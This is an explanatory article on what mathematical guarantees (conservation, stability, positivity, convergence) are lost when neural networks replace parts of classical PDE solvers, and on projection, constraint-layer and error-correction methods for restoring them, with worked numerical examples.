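# Guarantees lost when neural networks replace parts of a physics solver

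## What a classical solver guarantees and where networks are put into it

A partial differential equation relates how fast a quantity changes in time to how it varies in space. Such equations describe heat in a metal bar, air around a wing and the circulation of the atmosphere, but very few have solutions that can be written as a formula. Engineers and climate scientists therefore compute approximate solutions with programs called solvers. In a hybrid solver, a neural network (the learned component) computes some of the terms or steps, and classical numerical code computes the rest. Developers usually add the network to get a usable answer in less computing time. This puts at risk the mathematical guarantees that numerical analysts have been building into solvers since the 1920s. How many survive depends largely on which part of the program the network replaces.

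### From an equation to a program

Take a metal rod whose temperature T varies along its length x. The heat equation is

∂T/∂t = α ∂²T/∂x²

where α measures how quickly heat spreads through the metal. In words, a point warms up if it is colder than the average of its surroundings and cools down if it is hotter. The equation alone does not fix the temperature. It needs a starting profile, and it needs boundary conditions, which describe what happens at the two ends. A bath of boiling water might hold the left end at 100 °C, for instance, while insulation lets no heat through the right end.

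A computer cannot store a temperature for infinitely many points, so the solver divides the rod into short cells of width Δx, which together form the grid. For each cell it keeps one number, the cell average uⱼ, which is the mean temperature in cell number j. Time advances in jumps as well, each of length Δt, the time step. A cell's average changes only because heat crosses its faces, and the amount that crosses a face per unit time is the flux F. Counting flux to the right as positive, one step of the solver is

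new uⱼ = old uⱼ + (Δt/Δx) × (F at the left face − F at the right face).

This bookkeeping is exact if the fluxes are exact. But the flux depends on the slope of the temperature at the face, and the program stores only averages, so it has to estimate the flux. The simplest estimate uses the difference between the two adjacent averages: F = −α (uⱼ₊₁ − uⱼ)/Δx. Methods that store averages this way are called finite volume methods. Other methods store point values or the coefficients of simple functions, and the same questions arise for them in different notation.

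The solver treats a gas in a channel the same way, with three averages per cell (density, momentum and energy) and three fluxes per face. The gas is harder to simulate than the rod because it carries waves and can form shocks, thin fronts across which pressure and density jump.

### What a good solver guarantees

**Conservation.** Heat that leaves one cell through a face enters the neighbouring cell through the same face, because both cells use the same number F. The interior fluxes therefore cancel in the sum over the whole rod, which leaves

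d/dt (Σ uⱼ Δx) = F(left end) − F(right end).

The total can change only through the ends. In their review of classical and learned methods, *Partial Differential Equations in the Age of Machine Learning*, Nooraiepour, Both and colleagues (2026) stress that this holds to machine precision however coarse the grid is. That matters most in long runs, where a tiny spurious source of mass adds up.

**Boundary values.** At the hot end of the rod, T(0, t) = 100, and the code uses that value to compute the slope next to the end. At the insulated end, the code sets F = 0. At the solid wall of a gas channel, it sets the velocity through the wall to zero, so no mass crosses. The code imposes these conditions at every step, so they hold whatever happens elsewhere.

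**Admissible states.** Some numbers are arithmetically fine and physically impossible. A gas must have

ρ > 0 and p = (γ − 1)(E − ½ρv²) > 0,

where ρ is density, p pressure, E total energy, v velocity and γ a constant of the gas (about 1.4 for air). The pressure formula is a difference, and in fast flow it is a small difference between large numbers. If E is 100 and the kinetic part ½ρv² is 99, an error of two percent in E is enough to make the pressure negative. The speed of sound then becomes the square root of a negative number, and the run is over.

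**Stability.** Errors must not grow without limit. McGreivy and Hakim (2023), in *Invariant Preservation in Machine Learned PDE Solvers via Error Correction*, write the condition as

‖u at time t‖ ≤ C(t) × ‖u at time 0‖,

where the double bars stand for some measure of the size of the whole solution, and C may depend on the elapsed time but not on Δx or Δt.

The rod shows how this can fail. Suppose one cell starts at 100° and the rest at 0°. With r = αΔt/Δx², the update is new uⱼ = uⱼ + r(uⱼ₋₁ − 2uⱼ + uⱼ₊₁). When r = ¼, the hot cell drops to 50° and each neighbour rises to 25°, which is reasonable. When r = 1, the hot cell goes to −100° after one step, 300° after two and −700° after three. The temperatures still sum to exactly 100 after each of these steps. A run can therefore conserve heat while it blows up, so conservation and stability need separate arguments.

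For the rod the cure is to keep r at or below ½. Each new value is then a weighted mean of old ones and cannot leave their range. Waves bring a different limit, which Richard Courant, Kurt Friedrichs and Hans Lewy described in 1928 and which now carries their initials, the CFL condition:

c Δt/Δx ≤ 1,

where c is the speed of the fastest wave. In this form it applies to explicit schemes, which compute new values directly from old ones, when each cell uses only its immediate neighbours. If a wave crosses more than one cell in a step, the true solution depends on data that the formula never touches, and no choice of coefficients can repair that. Sound travels at about 340 metres per second, so still air on a grid of one-centimetre cells needs steps of less than 30 microseconds, or some 34,000 steps for one simulated second.

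The CFL condition is necessary for stability but not sufficient. Even when it is met, the solution grows if a code computes a moving wave's value at each cell face as the mean of the two adjacent cells and uses the simplest time step. Using the value from the upwind cell, the one the flow comes from, restores stability but smears the wave out. McGreivy and Hakim recall Godunov's theorem of 1959, which implies that monotone schemes, the safest class for such problems, are at most first-order accurate, so halving the cell size at best halves the error. The usual compromise is a limiter, a formula that reconstructs a slope inside each cell and flattens it near steep fronts. This gives up some invariants (quantities that the exact equation keeps constant, or allows to change in one direction only) but keeps enough of them to prove stability.

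**Convergence.** As the grid gets finer, the computed solution should approach the true one:

‖computed − exact‖ → 0 as Δx → 0 and Δt → 0.

This is hard to prove directly. Lax and Richtmyer (1956), in *Survey of the Stability of Linear Finite Difference Equations*, gave the standard workaround, now known as the Lax equivalence theorem. A scheme is consistent if the exact solution, put into the discrete formula, leaves a remainder that shrinks to zero as the grid is refined. For a well-posed linear problem (one whose solution exists, is unique and varies continuously with the data), a consistent linear scheme converges if and only if it is stable. Consistency can be checked by Taylor expansion and stability often with algebra, so both are easier to establish than convergence itself. However, according to the lecture notes *Lax Equivalence Theorem*, the main version covers only linear equations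 on periodic or infinite domains, and there are few results for nonlinear problems. A classical code for gas dynamics therefore already relies on partial theorems and grid-refinement tests, and a hybrid solver should be compared with those partial guarantees rather than with a complete proof.

### Why developers accept the trade

Halving the cell width of a three-dimensional grid increases the computation sixteenfold, because the grid has eight times as many cells and the CFL condition requires twice as many time steps. In *Machine learning accelerated computational fluid dynamics*, Kochkov, Smith and colleagues (2021) give the example of an aircraft wing two metres from front to back, around which the smallest eddies measure about a millionth of a metre. No computer can resolve both scales in one simulation.

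A solver that gives good answers on a coarse grid saves computation. According to McGreivy and Hakim, this is the main idea behind most learned components for time-dependent problems. The developer trains an update rule to be accurate at one large Δx, instead of designing one that becomes accurate as Δx goes to zero. This gives up classical convergence by design, so some error always remains. *From Numerical Simulators of PDEs to Neural Emulators and Back* (Köhler, 2026) compares this approach with older ways of reducing computation. An engineer who simplifies the physical model or cuts the numerical work short keeps control of the numerical guarantees, whereas developers who fit a surrogate to data often loosen those guarantees on purpose.

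The early work dates from 2018 to 2021. Bar-Sinai, Hoyer and colleagues trained a network to estimate derivatives (*Learning data driven discretizations for partial differential equations*, 2018) and solved one-dimensional equations on grids four to eight times coarser than standard finite differences allowed. Um, Brand and colleagues trained networks to correct a coarse solver's errors as it runs (*Solver-in-the-Loop*, 2020). Kochkov and colleagues applied both ideas to two-dimensional turbulence. Their solver matched the accuracy of grids eight to ten times finer in each direction and ran much faster than a baseline they chose themselves. These systems established two of the main places to put a network in a solver, though later work has moved on from them.

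### Five places for a network

| Place in the solver | What the network reads | What it returns | Guarantee exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flux, gradient or limiter in each cell | Averages in nearby cells | A face value, a slope or the coefficients of a formula | Stability, admissible states, convergence |
| Closure or source term | The resolved flow around a point | A stress, a heating rate or a reaction rate | Stability and uniqueness of the solution; also conservation, if the output is not a flux |
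| Corrector around the time step | The state before or after a classical step | An increment for every cell | Conservation, boundary values, admissible states, stability |
| Linear or pressure solve | The right-hand side or the current residual | A pressure field, a starting guess or a preconditioner | Conservation of mass, if no classical iteration follows |
| Wall treatment | The flow some distance from the wall | Friction or heat flux at the wall | The boundary condition, and with it the force on the wall |

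The flux is the safest of these positions for a network. Bar-Sinai and colleagues worked with Burgers' equation, a one-dimensional model of a fluid that forms shocks, and divided the computation into three stages. The network takes neighbouring cell averages and returns the coefficients of a derivative formula at each face. Ordinary code then computes the flux from that derivative with the exact expression in the equation, and the standard update is applied to the cells. The network may get a flux badly wrong, but both cells that share the face use the same wrong value, so the total is still conserved. The flux is no longer guaranteed to be stable or to keep the pressure positive. *A data-driven learned discretization approach in finite volume schemes* (2024) extends this line of work to one- and two-dimensional problems with varying boundary conditions, and cites several attempts to learn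 the limiter.

A closure estimates what is lost in averaging. Suppose a cell contains equal parts of fluid moving at speeds 1 and 3. The mean speed is 2 and its square is 4, but the momentum equation needs the mean of the squares, which is 5. The solver stores only the mean speed, so it misses the difference of 1, which is the sub-grid stress. No formula recovers this stress from averages alone, so even classical modellers have to estimate it, which makes closures a natural target for learning. Nooraiepour and colleagues recommend, as a rule of thumb, learning what cannot be derived from first principles and computing the rest classically. They also describe a favourable case from solid mechanics, in which the network represents a convex energy function and the code obtains the stress as its derivative. This preserves the thermodynamics of the material and keeps the classical solver's problem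 well-posed, whereas a network that returns stresses directly guarantees neither.

The corrector has the most freedom. Kochkov and colleagues write it as

u = u\* + N(u\*),

where u\* is the state after a classical step on the coarse grid and N is the network. Um and colleagues apply theirs before the step instead. Either way the network can add anything to any cell, and nothing in the formula makes the additions cancel or keeps a density positive. Kochkov and colleagues, who tested this design against a network inside the flux, grant that the corrector is simpler to program and potentially more flexible, but note that it has less of the physics built in.

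The pressure solve ensures that as much incompressible fluid flows into each cell as out of it. At every time step, the solver finds the pressure from a large linear system, Ap = b, usually by improving a guess until the residual b − Ap is small enough. A network can supply the first guess, as in one experiment by Um and colleagues, or act as a preconditioner, a transformation that makes the solver converge in fewer iterations. In either role, a bad network only slows the solve, provided the iteration still reaches its tolerance. Nooraiepour and colleagues consider the learned preconditioner the safest kind of learned component for work that needs certification, and think researchers have under-used it. If the solver instead takes the network's pressure as final, any remaining residual means that fluid appears or vanishes.

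Close to a wall the flow slows down within a very thin layer, and resolving that layer can take up most of a run's computing time. As *Emerging trends in machine learning for computational fluid dynamics* (2022) explains, a wall model computes the shear stress at the wall without resolving the layer, and it saves more computation at higher Reynolds numbers, which measure how strongly inertia outweighs friction in a flow. The solver then uses this stress as a boundary condition. When the wall model is a neural network, the accuracy of the stress depends on the training data instead of the grid.

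### Hard and soft constraints, offline and online tests

Developers can use a hard or a soft constraint to make a network's output satisfy a known property. A hard constraint holds for any values of the network's weights, because the program builds or corrects the output to satisfy it. A soft constraint is a penalty in the training loss, the quantity that training minimises, so it discourages violations but does not prevent them.

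In the derivative formula of Bar-Sinai and colleagues, the coefficients must add up to zero, since otherwise a flat field would appear to have a slope. They must also give the correct slope for a straight line. Bar-Sinai and colleagues put a fixed transformation after the network that turns any raw output into coefficients with both properties, so an untrained network with random weights satisfies them as well as a trained one. Adding the square of the coefficients' sum to the loss would only encourage training to make the sum small. However, Nooraiepour and colleagues point out that building in a property this way requires the developer to know in advance which property to enforce, and that the construction rarely carries over to a different equation.

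In an offline test, which turbulence researchers call a priori, the developer runs the network on stored inputs and scores its outputs against stored answers. In an online test, or a posteriori test, the network runs inside the solver, where its outputs affect its later inputs. A good offline score is weak evidence that the network will work well in the solver. Bar-Sinai and colleagues found that many models with low training loss were unstable when run forward in time, particularly without the conservative flux form and on equations with little dissipation. Um and colleagues explain that small errors push the state away from those in the training data, which makes the network less accurate and, in the worst case, makes the solver blow up.

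Their remedy was to put the solver inside the training loop, so that the network learns from states it has already altered. This improved accuracy by more than 70 percent over training on stored or pre-corrected data. Kochkov and colleagues similarly trained over 32 consecutive steps. Such training can improve accuracy, but it does not guarantee stability. Bar-Sinai and colleagues had earlier tried a loss that included the time-integrated solution, and reported that it helped in some cases but did not guarantee stability. McGreivy and Hakim state that no change to the model, the data or the loss can guarantee it.

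### Errors bounded by deduction, accuracy inferred from data

Nooraiepour and colleagues centre their review on the distinction between deductive and inductive methods. Classical methods are deductive. Their error bounds follow from the equation, the smoothness of its solution and the grid size, and apply to any input that meets the assumptions. Learned methods are inductive, meaning that developers measure accuracy on examples and expect it to hold for similar cases. Classical schemes tend to fail in recognisable ways, with oscillations near a shock or a violated time-step limit, and there is usually a known remedy. A network used outside the range of conditions its training data cover can return a wrong but plausible field with no sign of trouble.

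Very high measured accuracy does not guarantee that a network has learned the right function. Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Classical, Machine Learning, and Hybrid Solvers for Partial Differential Equations*, rebuilt a published network that replaces a whole solver and is supposed to learn the equation's Green's function, the response to a single point source. They set up the problem so that a correct model would have to contain the true Green's function. One of their models reached a test error of 1.1 × 10⁻⁷, but the function it had learned was asymmetric and violated the boundary condition.

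A hybrid solver mixes both kinds of knowledge, and Nooraiepour and colleagues propose to keep separate accounts:

total error ≲ discretization error + network error + coupling error.

The discretization error is the error the classical scheme would make with a perfect closure or flux in place of the network, and classical theory still bounds it. Developers measure the network error on data from the training regime, but there is no certified rate at which more data or a larger network would reduce it. The coupling error is whatever the combined program adds when its two parts act on each other's output. Nooraiepour and colleagues know of no way to estimate it from a finished run.

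## How a learned update breaks conservation, and how it is restored

A finite volume code conserves the total as long as neighbouring cells use the same flux across their shared face, even if that flux is wrong. A very accurate network can still let the total drift if it predicts each cell's update directly instead of the fluxes.

### Four cells in a ring

Take four cells joined in a ring, so that there are no ends to worry about, and set Δx and Δt to 1. The cells hold 4, 1, 3 and 2 units of some substance, 10 in all. Write F₁₂ for the flux from cell 1 into cell 2, and so on round to F₄₁. One step is then

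new u₁ = u₁ + F₄₁ − F₁₂
new u₂ = u₂ + F₁₂ − F₂₃
new u₃ = u₃ + F₂₃ − F₃₄
new u₄ = u₄ + F₃₄ − F₄₁

Add the four lines. Every flux appears once with a plus and once with a minus, so all of them drop out and the new total equals the old one. Mathematicians say that such a sum telescopes. The argument never uses the values of the fluxes, so it holds for any numbers a network might supply:

| What the network returns | Cells after one step | Total |
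|---|---|---|
| Four plausible fluxes: 1, −0.5, 0.7, 0.2 | 3.2, 2.5, 1.8, 2.5 | 10 |
| Four absurd fluxes: 7, −20, 3, 100 | 97, 28, −20, −95 | 10 |
| Four changes, one per cell: −0.79, 1.51, −1.19, 0.49 | 3.21, 2.51, 1.81, 2.49 | 10.02 |

In the last row, the network predicts how much each cell changes (its tendency) instead of what crosses the faces. If the plausible fluxes are the true ones, each of its four predictions is off by only 0.01. But nothing forces the four errors to cancel, and here they add up to 0.02 units of new substance. A corrector can create or destroy substance for the same reason.

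The cells on either side of a face must also share a single flux. If the code calls the network once per cell to predict both of that cell's fluxes, neighbouring cells can receive different values for the face between them, and those values no longer cancel.

### How fast the total drifts

Suppose a learned component adds 0.00001 of the initial mass at every step. The network would look excellent in an offline test, but after 100,000 steps the total mass would have doubled. For the still air on one-centimetre cells in the previous section, 100,000 steps is about three simulated seconds.

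The total drift depends on whether the errors keep the same sign. If each step were equally likely to add or remove that amount, independently of the others, the typical drift after 100,000 steps would be only about 0.3 percent, because random errors grow with the square root of the number of steps. But a network's errors are rarely independent, because its inputs are similar from one step to the next, so the errors tend to repeat.

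Climate models are especially vulnerable to conservation errors because their simulations span decades and the changes they are used to detect are small. Beucler, Pritchard and colleagues (2019) warn in *Enforcing Analytic Constraints in Neural-Networks Emulating Physical Systems* that the energy a learned component creates by mistake may exceed the extra heating from greenhouse gases.

### Learning the flux, or projecting the output

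The cleanest repair is to have the network return one flux per cell face and let classical code do the rest of the update. This adds no run time and makes conservation a hard constraint. It is not always an option, because the developer may want the freedom of a corrector, and some processes, such as condensation in a cloud, do not move a substance across cell faces.

The developer can then let the network return what it likes and correct the output afterwards. Suppose the output is a list of cell values u, and the law can be written as a linear constraint Cu = b. For total mass on an even grid, C is a row of ones (times Δx) and b is the known total. The natural choice is the list v that satisfies Cv = b and lies closest to u in the least-squares sense. The shortest way from u to the set of permitted states runs at right angles to that set, which means along the rows of C, so v = u − Cᵀλ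 for some λ. Putting this into Cv = b gives λ = (CCᵀ)⁻¹(Cu − b), and therefore

v = u − Cᵀ(CCᵀ)⁻¹(Cu − b).

This is a projection. On the ring, Cu − b is 0.02 and CCᵀ is 4, so the formula subtracts 0.005 from each cell. For a single total, projection subtracts the mean error from each cell.

If the true solution also satisfies the constraint, projection never increases the sum of squared errors. The raw output u, the corrected state v and the true solution then form a right triangle, and the side from u to the true solution is the longest, so the side from v to the true solution cannot exceed it.

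Hansen, Maddix and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Physical Models that Can Respect Conservation Laws*, proposed a refinement called ProbConserv. Their network replaces a whole solver, but the correction works on any output that comes with an error estimate. The network predicts a value at each point together with a variance, which expresses how unsure the prediction is. With these variances (and any covariances) in a matrix Σ, the correction becomes

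v = u − ΣCᵀ(CΣCᵀ)⁻¹(Cu − b),

and the uncertain points absorb most of it. If cell 2 of the ring had a variance of 7 and the other cells a variance of 1, cell 2 would give up 0.014 and each of the others 0.002.

Hansen and colleagues tested this on a family of diffusion-like equations, from ordinary heat flow to the Stefan problem, in which a sharp front moves through a material. In the porous medium equation the diffusivity is uᵐ, and the front gets steeper as m grows. These are their mean squared errors, in units of 10⁻⁴:

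| Test | No constraint | Penalty in the loss | Plain projection | Weighted projection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heat flow | 1.71 | 2.24 | 1.37 | 1.55 |
| Porous medium, m = 1 | 0.94 | 1.11 | 0.43 | 0.17 |
| Porous medium, m = 3 | 1.90 | 2.06 | 1.86 | 2.10 |
| Porous medium, m = 6 | 7.67 | 7.82 | 7.61 | 10.4 |
| Stefan problem | 53.8 | 68.1 | 51.8 | 18.9 |

Both projections conserved mass exactly. The penalty, a soft constraint that added the equation's residual to the training loss, did not conserve it exactly, and on the Stefan problem the violation was larger than with no constraint. Plain projection lowered the error in every row, as the triangle argument implies, but often by very little. It also put mass into the region ahead of the Stefan front, which should be empty.

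Weighted projection is riskier. It did far better on the Stefan problem but clearly worse at m = 6, where it raised the error from 7.67 to 10.4. Hansen and colleagues prove that the corrected prediction moves closer to the truth in a distance weighted by the network's own variances, but the ordinary error can still increase. At m = 6 the correction reduced errors behind the front and increased them just ahead of it. The weighted version is therefore only as reliable as the network's variances, and a developer who can't trust them is probably better off with the unweighted formula.

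### Computing one output as the remainder of a budget

Atmospheric models can build in a linear law another way. They divide the atmosphere into vertical columns, and a learned component often computes the effects of clouds and convection within one column. Its outputs must balance, so if evaporation adds 3 millimetres of water a day and 5 millimetres fall as rain, the air in the column must lose 2. The network can predict all but one of the terms, and the code can compute the last by subtraction.

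Beucler and colleagues built conservation into the network as constraint layers. Their network takes the state of an atmospheric column and returns 216 numbers, including heating and moistening rates at 30 levels. The budgets for energy, water, longwave radiation and shortwave radiation must close. The trainable part computes 212 of the outputs, and fixed layers solve the four budget equations for the other four. These layers are present during training, so the loss includes those four outputs and the network learns to make them accurate. Computing them by subtraction only after training would leave them out of the loss.

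In offline tests on a simulated planet covered by ocean, networks with constraint layers closed the budgets to about 10⁻⁹ percent, and their mean squared error was within 3 percent of that of the best unconstrained network. Networks with a penalty in the loss had to trade accuracy against conservation, and the unconstrained network could violate the budgets more than a simple linear regression did. With constraint layers, however, the outputs computed as remainders had systematically larger errors, because each remainder includes the errors in all the other terms. Giving these outputs extra weight in the loss reduced their errors.

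The choice of remainder therefore matters. NeuralGCM, a hybrid atmospheric model from Google Research, originally computed only the difference between precipitation and evaporation. In *Neural general circulation models optimized to predict satellite-based precipitation observations*, Yuval, Langmore and colleagues (2024) added a small network to predict precipitation, with a cut-off that keeps its output at or above zero, and calculated evaporation as the remainder of the column's water budget. They also tried predicting evaporation with a network and calculating precipitation as the remainder. That version was better in many respects, but it could produce negative precipitation.

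A budget closed in this way is weak evidence that its terms are right. The main version calculates evaporation as the remainder that balances the budget, so if the network predicts too much rain, the model increases evaporation to match. Engineers who use such a model therefore need to compare the remainder with observations.

### Local and global conservation

Global conservation means that the total over the domain changes only by what crosses the outer boundary. Local conservation requires the same of every cell, with neighbouring cells using the same flux at the face they share. Local conservation implies global conservation because the fluxes at interior faces cancel when summed over all cells. The converse is false, and the difference matters physically.

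Suppose the excess of 0.02 on the ring came entirely from an error in cell 2. Subtracting the mean takes 0.005 from each cell. Cell 2 keeps three quarters of the excess, and the other cells immediately lose substance to offset it, even cell 4 on the far side, where there was no error. Some set of fluxes would still produce this result, because any changes on a ring that add up to zero can be written as flux differences. But the flux at a given face would then depend on errors on the other side of the domain, which no physical flux does.

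Weather forecasting has a large-scale example. Sha, Schreck and colleagues (2025), in *Improving AI weather prediction models using global mass and energy conservation schemes*, corrected the output of FuXi, a network that replaces the entire forecast model, after each six-hour step. *Investigating the use of terrain-following coordinates in AI-driven precipitation forecasts* (2025) gives their rule for water as a formula:

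corrected rain in a cell = predicted rain in the cell × (global rain that closes the budget / predicted global rain).

If closing the budget requires 2 percent less rain, the correction reduces rain by 2 percent in every cell. Unlike subtracting a mean, multiplying keeps dry places dry. But an error over the Pacific still changes the rain in Europe within the same step, although even a sound wave takes about 16 hours to travel halfway round the Earth.

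Sha and colleagues report that the network forecasts better with the corrections than without them, with larger gains at longer lead times and much less spurious drizzle. This is surprising because the historical data used for training and scoring do not strictly conserve mass and energy. The non-local correction seems harmless for a ten-day forecast, but it would be a poor choice for a problem that depends on when a signal arrives, such as predicting when a blast wave reaches a wall.

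A developer can also train the correction. *Adaptive Correction for Ensuring Conservation Laws in Neural Operators* (2025) adds a small network that learns the correction's coefficients, again for networks that replace a whole solver. The learned correction strictly enforces the chosen laws, though still globally, and it improved accuracy on all three architectures tested.

### Keeping a correction inside each element

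Discontinuous Galerkin (DG) solvers, a relative of finite volume methods, show how to make a flexible correction conserve locally. They divide the domain into elements and store a polynomial in each one, so an element has an average and also a slope and perhaps higher terms. Kang and Constantinescu (2023), in *Differentiable DG with Neural Operator Source Term Correction*, took a DG solver with straight-line profiles, which is fast but smears out vortices, and added a network S as a source term:

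du/dt = R(u) + S(u),

where R is the classical DG update. In this plain form the network can create or destroy mass in any element.

Their repair uses Legendre polynomials, a standard set of polynomials for representing functions on an interval. The lowest one is constant and all the others integrate to zero, so only the constant's coefficient affects the mass in an element. Kang and Constantinescu fix this coefficient at zero in the density source, and the network sets the rest. The network can then tilt or bend the density profile within an element but cannot change the mass there. Mass still passes between elements, but only through the classical fluxes. Time-stepping methods that combine several intermediate stages also conserve the total mass, because the total mass is a linear function of the state and each stage leaves it unchanged.

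Both versions were tested on a shear layer that rolls up into vortices. The training data covered times 2 to 2.7, and the test run continued to time 10. The total mass drifted with the unconstrained source, while its relative change stayed around 10⁻⁷ with the conserving source, which is rounding error in single precision.

The effect on accuracy was less clear-cut. The unconstrained version started out more accurate, but by time 4 its density error exceeded that of the coarse solver without a network. The conserving version kept its advantage over the coarse solver until time 5. Adding a penalty on large network weights extended this to time 6.4, though the advantage was then small throughout. Conservation therefore delayed the point at which the network made the solver worse, but did not prevent it.

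The group has since tried a more restrictive design. *SciML Project*, a web page by Jung, Kang and Constantinescu, describes a 2026 paper by Jung and Constantinescu that treats incompressible flow with finite elements. The network predicts coefficients for terms in the discrete equations, such as an additional non-negative viscosity, rather than adding a free source term. The equation that enforces incompressibility is unchanged. The page reports better long-run accuracy in benchmark studies than with unconstrained corrections, but also that the developer must decide in advance which terms the network may adjust.

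### McGreivy and Hakim's error-correcting algorithm

Conserving the total does not make a solver stable, as the heated rod in the previous section showed. McGreivy and Hakim therefore designed a correction that also controls a quadratic quantity, half the sum of the squared cell values times Δx. In many equations for waves and flows, this quantity never grows in a closed or periodic domain. If the solver also keeps it from growing, no cell value can grow without bound, because its square alone would exceed the initial sum of squares. This gives the stability condition of the previous section with C = 1.

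The method is easiest to follow for a network that supplies fluxes, where mass is already safe. A flux F from cell j to cell j+1 lowers one value and raises the other, so it changes half the sum of squares at the rate F × (uⱼ₊₁ − uⱼ). Flow from a fuller cell to an emptier one reduces the sum, and flow in the opposite direction increases it. Over the whole ring the rate is

R = Σ Fⱼ₊½ (uⱼ₊₁ − uⱼ),

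where Fⱼ₊½ is the flux at the face between cells j and j+1. At each time step the algorithm does the following:

1. Compute R from the network's fluxes.
2. If R is zero or negative, use the fluxes as they are.
3. If R is positive, choose a permitted rate R′, normally zero, and replace every flux by

Fⱼ₊½ + (R′ − R) Gⱼ₊½ / Σ Gₖ₊½ (uₖ₊₁ − uₖ).

The developer may choose any G that does not make the denominator zero. McGreivy and Hakim use Gⱼ₊½ = uⱼ₊₁ − uⱼ, which is equivalent to adding the same small amount of diffusion everywhere. Inserting the new fluxes into the formula for R gives exactly R′.

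On the ring with values 4, 1, 3 and 2, suppose the network sends 3 units from cell 2 to cell 1, from the emptiest cell to the fullest, and nothing across the other faces. Then R = (−3) × (1 − 4) = 9. The differences between neighbours are −3, 2, −1 and 2, and their squares add up to 18, twice R, so the algorithm subtracts half of each difference from the corresponding flux. The four fluxes become −1.5, −1, 0.5 and −1, and R is now 4.5 − 2 − 0.5 − 2 = 0. Half of the uphill flow remains, and downhill flows at the other faces cancel its contribution to R.

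The correction deliberately leaves some of the uphill flow, which a classical limiter would have forbidden. In two-dimensional turbulence, eddies too small for the grid sometimes feed structure back into the resolved flow, so a closure that rules this out everywhere is inaccurate. The flow only has to be downhill on balance over the whole domain. The drawback is that the correction is global and violates the finite speed at which information travels in such equations. McGreivy and Hakim concede this and consider it small compared with a guarantee of stability.

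If the network returns a tendency N for each cell, the algorithm needs an extra step at the start, which subtracts the mean of N to restore conservation of the total. It then adds a multiple of a diffusion term to control the sum of squares. The diffusion term must have zero mean, or the total would change again. For the two-dimensional flow of an ideal fluid, McGreivy and Hakim add a further projection that conserves energy, and for gases they control entropy instead of the sum of squares.

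This correction controls the rate of change at one instant, but a real solver takes finite steps. In the example, a simple step of length 0.1 with the corrected fluxes raises the sum of squares from 30 to 30.05, even though R is zero. A better time-stepping method and a short enough step usually fix this. McGreivy and Hakim also derive a version for networks that predict the whole jump Δu over a step. The sum of squares then changes by 2Σ u Δu + Σ (Δu)², so the size of the correction comes from a quadratic equation. That equation can have no real solution, typically because the network's jump was too inaccurate for the length of the step. The guarantee then fails, and the solver again needs a shorter step.

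A solver should not hold the sum of squares exactly constant, even where the original equation does. Averaging lowers the sum of squares, as it did for the cell with fluid at speeds 1 and 3 in the previous section. So the sum of squares of the true cell averages falls as a flow develops structure finer than the grid. When McGreivy and Hakim held this sum constant in a simulation of two-dimensional flow, the solution filled with spurious ripples and became less accurate.

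### What the correction costs

In McGreivy and Hakim's tests on closed and periodic domains, the error-correcting algorithm barely reduced accuracy, because an accurate network rarely violates the limit and the algorithm therefore rarely acts. For waves carried along at constant speed, they compared it with two classical remedies, a bias towards the upwind value and a limiter. Both made the learned solver stable, but they smeared the solution so much on coarse grids that it lost its advantage over classical methods. The error-correcting version matched the unconstrained network on grids of 16 and 32 cells, and remained stable on grids of 8 and 64 cells, where the unconstrained network blew up.

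They found the same for Burgers' equation, for two-dimensional incompressible flow and for a gas in a periodic channel. The Burgers test used their own reconstruction of Bar-Sinai and colleagues' solver, which was less accurate than the original, and they could not identify why. Most of the networks were deliberately simple, so these tests support the claim that the correction does not make a good solver worse, but provide little evidence of how good a learned solver can be.

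Entropy violations are harder to detect in open domains, where gas flows in and out, because the check depends on the entropy flux across the boundary, which is uncertain. McGreivy and Hakim tried two natural estimates of this flux, one from the prescribed boundary values and one from the nearest cell. Either could trigger too much diffusion and reduce accuracy. Taking the smaller of the two worked on grids of 8 cells or more but still made results worse on a grid of 4. This is a serious restriction because most engineering flows have an inlet and an outlet. Projection onto a known total has the same weakness, since b also depends on the boundary fluxes in an open domain.

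### The right total in the wrong place

Perhaps the most instructive of McGreivy and Hakim's examples contains no neural network. They solved Burgers' equation with a simple scheme that multiplies each cell's value by the local slope instead of using fluxes, and loses mass. Applying the correction kept the total mass constant, but the shock still travelled at the wrong speed.

A local balance sets the speed of a shock. The mass that accumulates at the front must equal what flows in from behind minus what flows out ahead. In Burgers' equation, a front between the values 2 and 0 should move at speed 1. In the simple scheme it does not move at all, because the scheme multiplies each cell's value by the slope, and the cell ahead of the front contains 0. Subtracting a mean spreads the missing mass evenly over the domain instead of delivering it to the front. A shared flux at each face would maintain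 the local balance, but the flux must also be accurate, which conservation does not guarantee.

Similarly, in a column of air, Beucler and colleagues' constraint layers close the energy budget for any network weights, but the network may still put the heating at the wrong height. The researchers also caution that obeying the budgets does not guarantee good results far outside the training data, for example in the tropics of a warmer climate. A correct total does not keep the individual values physically possible either. With the absurd fluxes on the ring, the four cells still held exactly 10 units in total, but two of them held −20 and −95.

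## Keeping density and pressure positive, and entropy within its law

A solver can conserve mass exactly and still compute a negative gas density or a physically impossible shock. Classical codes use limiters to prevent negative values and an entropy condition to rule out such shocks. Both safeguards depend on how the solver calculates fluxes, and developers often put the network in that calculation.

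### How positive averages lead to a negative density

To reach second-order accuracy, a finite volume solver gives each cell a sloping profile instead of a flat one, a step called reconstruction. It then computes the fluxes from the profile's values at the faces. Suppose three neighbouring cells hold gas with densities 1.0, 0.2 and 0.1. The slope estimated from the two outer cells is (0.1 − 1.0)/2 = −0.45 per cell width in the middle one. The right-hand face is half a cell from the centre, so the density there is 0.2 − 0.225 = −0.025. All three averages are positive, but the flux calculation uses the speed of sound at the face, which is undefined for a gas of negative density.

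The admissible states of a gas form a convex set, so any weighted mean of admissible states is also admissible. Simple first-order schemes use a flat profile in each cell. If the time step is short enough, each new cell average is a weighted mean of admissible states and therefore stays in the set. According to *Invariant domain preserving limiting of time explicit and time implicit discretizations* (2026), the Godunov and Lax–Friedrichs schemes have this property, but more accurate schemes may lack it. *Efficient optimization-based invariant-domain-preserving limiters in solving gas dynamics equations* (2025) stresses that a run needs positivity to stay stable as well as physically meaningful, especially with very fast shocks and blast waves.

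A limiter repairs the profile by multiplying its slope by a factor φ between 0 and 1. Zhang and Shu's scaling limiter reduces φ just enough to make density and pressure positive. It provably preserves positivity and accuracy, but *A Sweeping Positivity-Preserving High Order Finite Difference WENO Scheme for Euler Equations* (2025) notes that the proof requires a strict limit on the time step. A code can also blend the accurate flux with a first-order one. *High Order Numerical Methods Preserving Invariant Domain for Hyperbolic and Related Systems* (2025) describes a version that makes the density positive first and then the pressure.

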